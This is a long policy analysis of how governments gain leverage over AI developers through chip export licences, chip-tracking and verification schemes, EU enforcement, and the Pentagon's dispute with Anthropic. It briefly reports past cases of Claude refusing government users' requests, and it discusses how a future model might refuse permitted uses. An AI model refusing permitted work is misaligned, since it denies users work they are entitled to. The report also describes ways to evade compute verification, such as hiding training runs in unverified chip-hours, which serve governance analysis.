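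China's own EUV machines are much further off. According to Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, a laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025, partly by taking apart older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made working chips by the end of that year. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The mirrors are a particular problem because China's optical institutes still lag behind Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML.

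The light source is another. In autumn 2026 the Chinese company Langdao Silex presented one that produces just over 15 watts and said turning it into a product would take three to five years. Nobody has independently checked Langdao's figures. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that sources of 125 to 150 watts in an earlier generation of ASML machines were too weak for large-scale production. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China could demonstrate a machine once but is unlikely to have one fit for mass production within the next decade (The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*).

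Opponents of the controls say the controls have driven China to build these machines. Dassen makes this argument about the MATCH Act, and ORF Middle East makes it about EUV. The timing partly supports it, since Aishengna dates from August 2023, after the Dutch rule was published but before it took effect. But China was already spending tens of billions of dollars on chipmaking before the dispute over immersion machines began, and ASML has an obvious interest in the argument. The controls probably sped up the work, but nobody knows by how much.

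Chinese progress matters most for the timing of further controls. China's two main memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so a new ban on sales would hurt them little before about 2029. By then Chinese suppliers might be able to fill part of the gap. A ban on servicing would work faster, because plants without ASML's engineers would produce increasing numbers of faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. But a servicing ban would also give every Chinese chipmaker, even those that would rather keep buying from ASML, a reason to accept a worse Chinese machine.

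EUV is likely to remain a chokepoint for longer, perhaps well into the 2030s. But China already gets no EUV machines, so threatening to withhold them would add no pressure. The Netherlands and the United States could use the machines to get China to accept a safety requirement only by offering to sell them, which would defeat the purpose of the export controls.

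## Attaching conditions to the sale of AI chips

The United States does not want EUV machines sold to China, but it wants to sell AI chips to most of the world, so it can ask for something in return for the chips. Since 2023 it has asked foreign buyers to remove Chinese equipment, guard their data centres, identify their customers and invest in America. None of its main demands has concerned how buyers test or train their models.

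### How a licence becomes a bargaining tool

Companies have a reason to bargain for a licence only if selling without one is illegal, so the first step is to ban unlicensed exports of certain chips to certain countries or customers. A company that wants to ship the chips, usually a chip designer or a server maker, then applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and must state who will receive them, where, and for what purpose. The State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application, and BIS can refuse it, approve it or approve it with conditions.

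BIS can require the seller to monitor the chips and report where they are. It can require the buyer to guard its buildings, screen its customers and not resell the chips. It can also ask the buyer's government to promise that the chips will stay in the country. The United States claims jurisdiction over the chips abroad under its export law, but an American court can do little to a foreign buyer with no staff or property in the United States. Such a buyer complies mainly because it wants more chips.

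BIS relies heavily on sellers' and buyers' records to check compliance. Its officers can also visit a data centre before or after a shipment, but only about a dozen were stationed abroad in 2025. An American seller that breaks the conditions risks fines, a ban on exporting, and prison for the people responsible. A foreign buyer risks being put on the Entity List and losing future supplies.

Losing those supplies is a serious threat because Nvidia's main rivals outside China are also American, so a buyer that BIS turns away can't simply buy from AMD instead. *America's AI chip rules keep changing*, published by Tom's Hardware, quotes Chris McGuire, a former US security official, as saying that the alternative to American AI chips is "no AI chips", rather than Chinese ones.

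### What the United States has asked for

The table lists the main demands since 2023, leaving aside the terms for sales to China.

| Demand | Main terms | Type | Did buyers meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42, 2023–24 | Remove Chinese hardware | Security | Largely, by G42's account |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Meet security standards in order to buy in bulk | Security | Unknown, because the US never enforced it |
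| Gulf deals, from May 2025 | Keep chips secure; invest in the US | Security and investment | Partly; both governments made the promises, but the investment will take years |
| Draft rule, March 2026 | Stricter terms for larger purchases | Security and investment | Never in force |
| Rule of November 2026 | Get licences for five more countries; screen data-centre customers | Security | Too early to tell |

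G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, used equipment from Huawei and had invested in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023, after American pressure, its chief executive told the *Financial Times* that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April, with the support of the American and Emirati governments. G42 is the clearest case of a buyer changing its conduct to get American technology, although the public evidence that it removed the Chinese hardware comes mainly from G42. The Commerce Department did not approve large direct sales to G42 until November 2025, almost two years after that interview, when it allowed the company to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

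The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have turned such bargains into a general system. It would have let 18 close allies buy chips almost freely, excluded China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and limited how many chips all other countries could have. Companies could have exceeded the limits if they protected their data centres to the standard the American government sets for its own sensitive cloud services, and reported on their chips. The White House fact sheet, reproduced by The FPS Review, called for "critical security and trust standards".

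The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This restriction came closer than the other measures to regulating the models themselves, but its purpose was to keep the weights from rivals. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

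The US government negotiated with governments one at a time instead. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia agreed to buy American chips and invest in the United States, and the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those it was building at home. Saudi Arabia also had to give government assurances before it could buy advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*.

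The March 2026 draft would have extended this approach to the rest of the world. Sales of fewer than 1,000 chips could have avoided a licence if the exporter monitored them and the buyer ran software that prevented the chips from joining a larger cluster. Buyers of up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments. Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also have required visits by American officials. For larger installations, the buyer's country might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

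The demand for investment thus applied where buyers wanted the most chips and the United States had the most leverage. Wagner's argument would predict this from a government that can turn its bargaining advantage into money or something close to it. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, worried that the administration wanted the licences "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". The administration withdrew the draft the same month.

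The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion to China. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) states that sales to the Emirates also need a licence, unless they involve only companies that the United States has already approved.

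Another part of the rule applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other restricted countries. This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026, citing TechCrunch). Data centres that already provide more than the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

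The rule also gives sellers along the supply chain a reason to ask about ownership, which they would otherwise have little reason to do. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. A future rule could make suppliers ask whether a customer has tested its models, but the answer would be useful only if somebody could check it.

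### Checking where chips are

Location is the easiest condition to check. Inspectors can visit a data centre and count the chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests adding security cameras to make sure the chips stay there. But a quick count can be wrong. A News describes an American indictment alleging that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummy machines.

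A remote check of a chip's location measures how long a signal takes to travel. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature 4 milliseconds later. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so the signal has covered at most 800 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. Its owner could make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it look nearer.

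The weak point is the secret key that the chip uses to sign its responses. If someone extracted the key, a computer in Singapore could send signed responses in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect remote checks to require chips with better protection against tampering.

A chip can report its location without giving anyone the power to turn it off. Nvidia's objection in August 2025 was that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements.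 Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

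Congress was investigating Nvidia's compliance with export controls at the time and was close to requiring tracking by law. The announcement is therefore good evidence that political pressure can get a chip supplier to impose a condition on its customers, but weaker evidence that the customers will comply. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool currently covers just over 100,000 chips. That is about a ninth of the number the Commerce Department had approved for sale to China alone.

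The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" for detecting diversion. The department could choose remote signals or periodic audits, and Newsroom America lists a company's own attestation as another option. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits give a dishonest owner time to move things, and that inspections should be random or at very short notice. That criticism is sound, and an attestation would be an even weaker check than a periodic audit.

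By November the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to keep it in the final version (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Both chambers still had to pass the bill.

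### Checking who uses chips, and for what

A chip can help to prove where it is, but identifying who owns the company renting it takes company registers, contracts and payment records, and a shell company can keep its owner's name out of all of them. The November rule covers indirect control as well as ownership. It also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains a model for a Chinese company. A government would need the same information for any safety requirement, because it has to know which developer is using the chips before it can ask about the developer's models.

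The next possible condition is a limit on cluster size. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips working together, so this would restrict what they could easily train. To check this, inspectors would need to see the cables and switches that connect the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's answers to users, but not the far larger amounts of data that chips exchange during a big training run. The March draft's software condition for small buyers had a similar effect, although its purpose was security.

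Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, which makes such limits easier to evade. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run.

To enforce a limit on training itself, inspectors need to know what the chips were used for. One method is to require a data centre to log all its work. Inspectors then check the entries and work out whether the unverified time is enough for a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each running 720 hours a month, logs 7.2 million chip-hours a month. If inspectors can confirm 90 percent of that, 720,000 chip-hours a month remain unverified. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, so the data centre could hide a run of that size in four months.

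Inspectors could check an entry by repeating part of the work, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted with the developer's code. Measuring electricity use is less intrusive, but a developer could probably disguise its training as something else. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about adding a tamper-proof processor that checks what an AI chip is doing. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

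Model testing is the hardest requirement to verify through chips. An inspector needs evidence that the developer tested the same model it later released, that nobody interfered with the test, and that the test can detect the relevant danger. Some Nvidia chips have a protected mode that runs only code both sides have approved, which could help with the first two but not the third. Scher and Thiergart call the science of such tests immature, so a developer could meet every condition of its licence and still release a dangerous model.

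A licence could more realistically require a developer to declare its large training runs, admit outside testers and let its employees speak to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to help verify many kinds of claims. The evidence would come mostly from people, and chips would matter only because a developer that refused to comply could lose its supply. Their report assumes that a powerful state is trying to cheat, but commercial buyers would usually be easier to inspect, because they have fewer means of hiding things and may accept intrusive visits to get the chips.

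An export licence could impose a safety requirement on developers abroad and on American companies' foreign data centres, but it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. Those chips provide most of the leading American developers' computing power, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do much of their training on them.

### Chips already installed

A condition on new sales does not cover chips already in use. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had as much computing power as about 15 million H100s, and that the total was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the total would reach the equivalent of about 49 million H100s by the end of 2026. The table extends the trend to show how much computing power a condition on all new chips worldwide would not cover, assuming no old chips wear out.

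| End of year | Total, in H100 equivalents | Exempt if the condition starts in January 2027 | Exempt if it starts in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 49 million | 100% | 100% |
| 2027 | 161 million | 30% | 100% |
| 2028 | 530 million | 9% | 30% |

On this trend, the condition would cover most of the world's computing power within a year. If annual sales stayed at their 2026 level, it would cover only about 40 percent after a year. The older, exempt chips would keep working either way. A developer would need 0.2 percent of them to match a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about the size of the largest cluster in 2024. Delaying the condition by a year, as the Chip Security Act would allow, would more than triple the exempt computing power.

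The November rule also tries to cover some chips that are already installed. A data centre that starts using them for restricted customers above the limit needs a new authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

That threat works only on a data centre that wants more chips. Suppose a data centre earns $40 million a year from Chinese customers and expects to earn $60 million a year from chips it has not yet bought. It would rather give up the customers. But if it has finished expanding, it loses nothing by being refused more chips, so it can keep the customers. It may still need repairs and software updates, which would give the supplier some leverage, as with ASML's machines in China. Nvidia could also require its tracking software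 on older chips, though it has not said it will.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to attaching conditions is that chips can be smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Remote location checks would make smuggling harder, because a dummy server with a genuine label cannot produce the missing chip's signature. Even if some chips are still smuggled, conditions can affect the many buyers who want a legal supply, a warranty and technical support. But a developer that uses smuggled chips avoids all the conditions, and it may be the developer that most needs testing.

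Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without smuggling them. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows this gap by controlling the chips that go to the data centre, but companies can still rent chips if they stay under the limit. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 750 H100s in about five months, and a company could rent that many at each of several data centres that have no links with one another.

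The legal basis may also be open to challenge, since Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over rented computing (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Renting could then become easier to regulate than selling, because a cloud company can cut off a customer the same day, while a seller usually can't take back a chip it has sold.

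A third objection, that foreign companies will design American parts out of their products, is weaker in the short term because they can't do this quickly. They would have to avoid both the foreign direct product rule and the November rule, which still applies to American chips after a foreign company has built them into something else. A country that designed its own chip would still need a factory to make it. Under the new rule, chip factories need a licence to hand over many advanced chips unless the designer is on an approved list or comes from a trusted country. Holland & Knight note that even Israeli designers do not qualify automatically. An independent supply would therefore require both new chips and factories without American tools, and only China is trying to build such factories on a large scale. Over a decade or more the objection is stronger, because each new condition makes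 an independent supply more valuable.

Loss of trust among allies is harder to answer, because much of it has already happened. Within two years the United States issued one set of rules, abandoned it, drafted another, withdrew it and then brought in a third that took effect on the day it was published. Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export controls, told Tom's Hardware that companies did not know whether to build data centres in countries that might lose access to chips within months. The November rule also abolished a programme that gave foreign data centres easier access if they met security standards, so any company preparing to qualify lost that route. BIS also claimed that its older rules had always covered some rentals to Chinese companies, and advised the companies involved to report themselves.

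McGuire's point about the lack of alternatives explains why allies still buy American chips, but not why they should spend money on meeting conditions that may soon change. Published standards that applied equally to similar countries, as the Diffusion Rule's did within each group, would give them a better reason to comply. A safety requirement would also be easier to trust if it were separate from any demand for investment. Otherwise buyers might suspect that American officials would waive it in return for a large enough investment, and put off complying until they knew how much was enough.

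## Pressure on AI developers through markets, contracts and law

Export licences do not cover chips that developers use inside the United States, but a government can also put pressure on developers directly by restricting their access to customers, refusing to buy their models or passing laws that bind them. The EU and several American states use such powers to impose safety requirements. In 2026 the US Defense Department instead used its buying power to press Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its models.

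### What developers need

| Need | Who provides it | Governments with most control | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and its suppliers | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea | Refuse export licences |
| Cloud capacity | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States; countries that host data centres | Restrict rentals |
| Power | Utilities and power plants | US states; host countries | Delay permits and grid connections |
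| Capital | Technology companies, investment funds, Gulf state funds | United States, Gulf states | Block investments or attach terms |
| Customers | Businesses, consumers, public agencies | United States, EU, other large markets | Ban sales, impose fines, stop buying |
| Legal permission | Legislatures, regulators, courts | The developer's home country; each country where it sells | Require tests, reports or changes to models |

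The United States has some control over everything in the table, but that control gives it little leverage if developers can get the same thing elsewhere. Akimitsu points out that grids cannot connect new power supplies quickly, so a refused permit could set a developer back badly. But a developer can look for sites in several states at once, and many states want the investment. A market as large as the EU is harder to replace.

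### Access to the European market

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million, or up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year if that turnover was above €500 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

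The Commission sent developers requests for information in August 2026, and it can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. The requests only oblige developers to answer, so they are not evidence that any developer has changed how it tests a model.

A voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes how developers can meet their duties. Its safety chapter asks them to define unacceptable risks in advance, use outside evaluators in many cases and send the Commission a report on each new model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties as the others.

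How much the signatories conceded is unclear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the Code existed, so parts of it describe what they already did. The main change is that they must now answer to a regulator if they abandon those practices.

A developer would lose much more by leaving the EU than by paying the fine. OpenAI is an example, though all the available figures for its revenue are unaudited. Its chief financial officer said that annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. If turnover for the whole of 2025 was at most $20 billion, the largest possible fine in 2026 would be $600 million, or about three days' revenue at the rate Axios reported. If a tenth of OpenAI's revenue came from the EU, leaving would cost it $7 billion in sales every year, almost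 twelve times the fine. If half of those sales were profit, the lost profit would be almost six times the fine.

A developer would therefore pay the fine rather than leave the EU market, and it might also pay to avoid complying with a rule that would cost it $1 billion. The EU's power to withdraw a model from the market is a much stronger threat, because it puts all of the developer's European sales of that model at risk. Withdrawal would also hurt European users, but they could switch to another developer's model, so the EU can threaten one developer more easily than all of them at once.

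Italy has shown that a small version of this threat can work. In March 2023 its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a way for Europeans to keep their data out of training. These changes were a small burden for OpenAI. When the authority questioned the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

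Developers can also keep products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU Llama models that could interpret images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Meta gave most users these models free, so it lost little revenue by withholding them.

The American government and European companies pressed the EU to weaken or delay its rules. American diplomats objected to a draft of the Code in April 2025, and the final version appeared more than two months late. That July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies over the EU's digital rules in general, and named Mistral as a possible target.

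The EU's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in some regulated products. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule. The high-risk rules would have affected thousands of European companies, while the strictest rules on models apply to a few developers, most of them American. This fits Schoppa's finding about Japan that foreign pressure works best when it has domestic supporters.

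### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute over these terms.

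In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to lift its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The department held that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

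On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop anyone affiliated with the department from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

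Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, but negotiations continued, and on 4 March Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here".

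The agreement gave the department little leverage because it was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the agreement's annual value. Most of that loss would come from lost sales to other customers, and more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns. The department was using its contractors much as the United States uses SWIFT in financial sanctions, to threaten a greater loss than it could cause by ending its own purchases.

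### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws differ.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation by "any person" |
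| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November | Designation set aside | Designation in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She also found that the law did not let Hegseth ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She relied partly on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it.

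The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result under the broader law. The judges held that the limits Anthropic trains into Claude could count as manipulating the product even if the company meant well. They looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority worried a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected.

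The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate models already in use, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm says the court instead relied on Anthropic's control over training and updates, and on past cases in which Claude refused requests from government users. The one refusal described in detail in the California ruling is weak evidence, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

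The worry about future versions is more serious, because Anthropic could train one to refuse something the department considers permitted. The department tests each new model before using it, which should catch most such refusals but might miss one that appears only in unusual conditions.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military relies on. His objection is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, which both courts would allow, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for ordinary office work.

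Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress had meant to target sabotage, not companies that openly build safety restrictions into their products. Under the ruling, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being "designated a national security threat". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

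On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes might lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on.

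For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it. But the California injunction protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors, and most of the department's leverage came from that business.

### What the pressure achieved

Anthropic did not give up its last two limits in response to the threats of February 2026. It seems to have made its larger concession earlier, when it dropped most of its other restrictions during ordinary contract talks. At that stage the department had threatened nothing worse than using another supplier.

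Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater", but a competitor's private criticism is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work.

The dispute shows that a large customer can change a developer's terms without making its models safer. Hegseth's order of January 2026 put the same clause into every AI contract the department signed. A different secretary could use the same method to require every supplier to let outsiders test its models. Such a requirement might meet less resistance, since most leading developers already allow some outside testing.

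### State laws and the White House accord

Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, where governments can bind them by law whether or not they agree. Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models, but several states have, including Illinois (SB 315). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report such incidents.

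On 29 September 2026, four days after losing in Washington, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police". Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

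The legal difference matters less than it might seem, because the penalties in state laws are small. California can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes' revenue for a company earning $70 billion a year. A company that broke the accord might lose the president's favour, and Anthropic's experience shows how much that can hurt a company. Yet this pressure works only for demands that the president cares about, and he can drop them at any time. State laws, by contrast, require officials to apply the same rules to every company covered, and make developers publish information that investors, journalists and courts can use.

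None of the leading developers has its headquarters in Illinois, so the state's power over them comes mainly from access to its customers. The EU is in a similar position, but developers would find it harder to leave one American state than to leave Europe, because many customers work across state lines. The federal government could still weaken state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws it considers too burdensome.

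### When governments need the developers

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It gave selected organisations access for defensive security work instead of putting the model on general sale. Although the government was then arguing in court that Anthropic was a threat to national security, Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on Mythos. The California court cites press reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model.

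Federal agencies therefore wanted Mythos enough to work with a company the president had told them to drop. Anthropic got these talks without having to accept the department's terms. But there is no public sign that it used Mythos to demand anything in return. It also provided substantial free help with securing critical software.

Other governments had fewer ways to get access. An essay from the research organisation Forethought treats the handling of Mythos as a warning that middle powers could lose access to the best models. It recommends that these countries host data centres for developers in return for guaranteed access, use the models widely and invest in the companies that make them.

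Using more AI strengthens a country's bargaining position only if it can switch between developers, and could otherwise weaken it. The essay argues that the more a country uses a developer's models, the more the developer would lose by cutting it off. The country would also lose more. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $2 billion a year in a country whose companies gain $10 billion a year from the developer's models. If no other model will do, a cut-off costs the country five times as much as it costs the developer, and doubling the use doubles both losses. If a competitor's model could provide $9 billion of the gain, the country would lose only $1 billion, and the developer would be the more dependent side.

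Hosting data centres is a better idea because developers are short of computing power and would need years to rebuild elsewhere. But the US government could still forbid an American developer from honouring its promise of access to its models, leaving the host country with a data centre but not the models it wanted. Buying shares in a developer has the same weakness, and a minority shareholder usually cannot decide whom a company serves.

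### Refusing, relocating and withholding

A developer can refuse a government's demand more easily when it has many other customers and the courts limit how the government can punish it. Anthropic had both advantages. A small developer that relied on defence contracts might have given in within the three days.

A developer can stop selling in the EU without moving its staff or chips, but relocating from the United States is much less practical. The developer would need somewhere else to train its models, and most of the world's AI chips would still be subject to American export rules. The US government could also restrict it from transferring its existing models abroad. A threat to leave would be hard to believe unless another country had already built the data centres the developer needed.

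Models, like chips, are easier to withhold from customers who rent them. If the customer has its own copy, as the Defense Department did, that copy keeps working, and the developer can withhold only new versions. A developer's own government might also try to compel it to supply the model, as Hegseth threatened to do.

Competition makes it harder for developers to refuse a buyer's demands or withhold their models. Suppose three developers sell similar models to an agency. The agency would lose 10 a year if one withdrew but 100 if all three did. Each developer can ask for a concession worth up to 10. Together they could ask for up to 100, but each would gain by taking the contract that the other two refused. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only in their personal capacities. A joint refusal to sell could also lead to an antitrust case.

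A safety requirement that covers every developer in a market reverses this effect. No developer can take a customer from a competitor by ignoring the rule, so each has less reason to resist it than to resist a condition that applies to it alone. Competition also means that a government loses less by excluding a developer that refuses to comply, as long as a compliant one offers a similar model. The government is in a weaker position when one developer has a clear lead, as Anthropic seemed to have with Mythos in April 2026, but only until a competitor catches up.

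## Proposals for a coalition of chip-producing states

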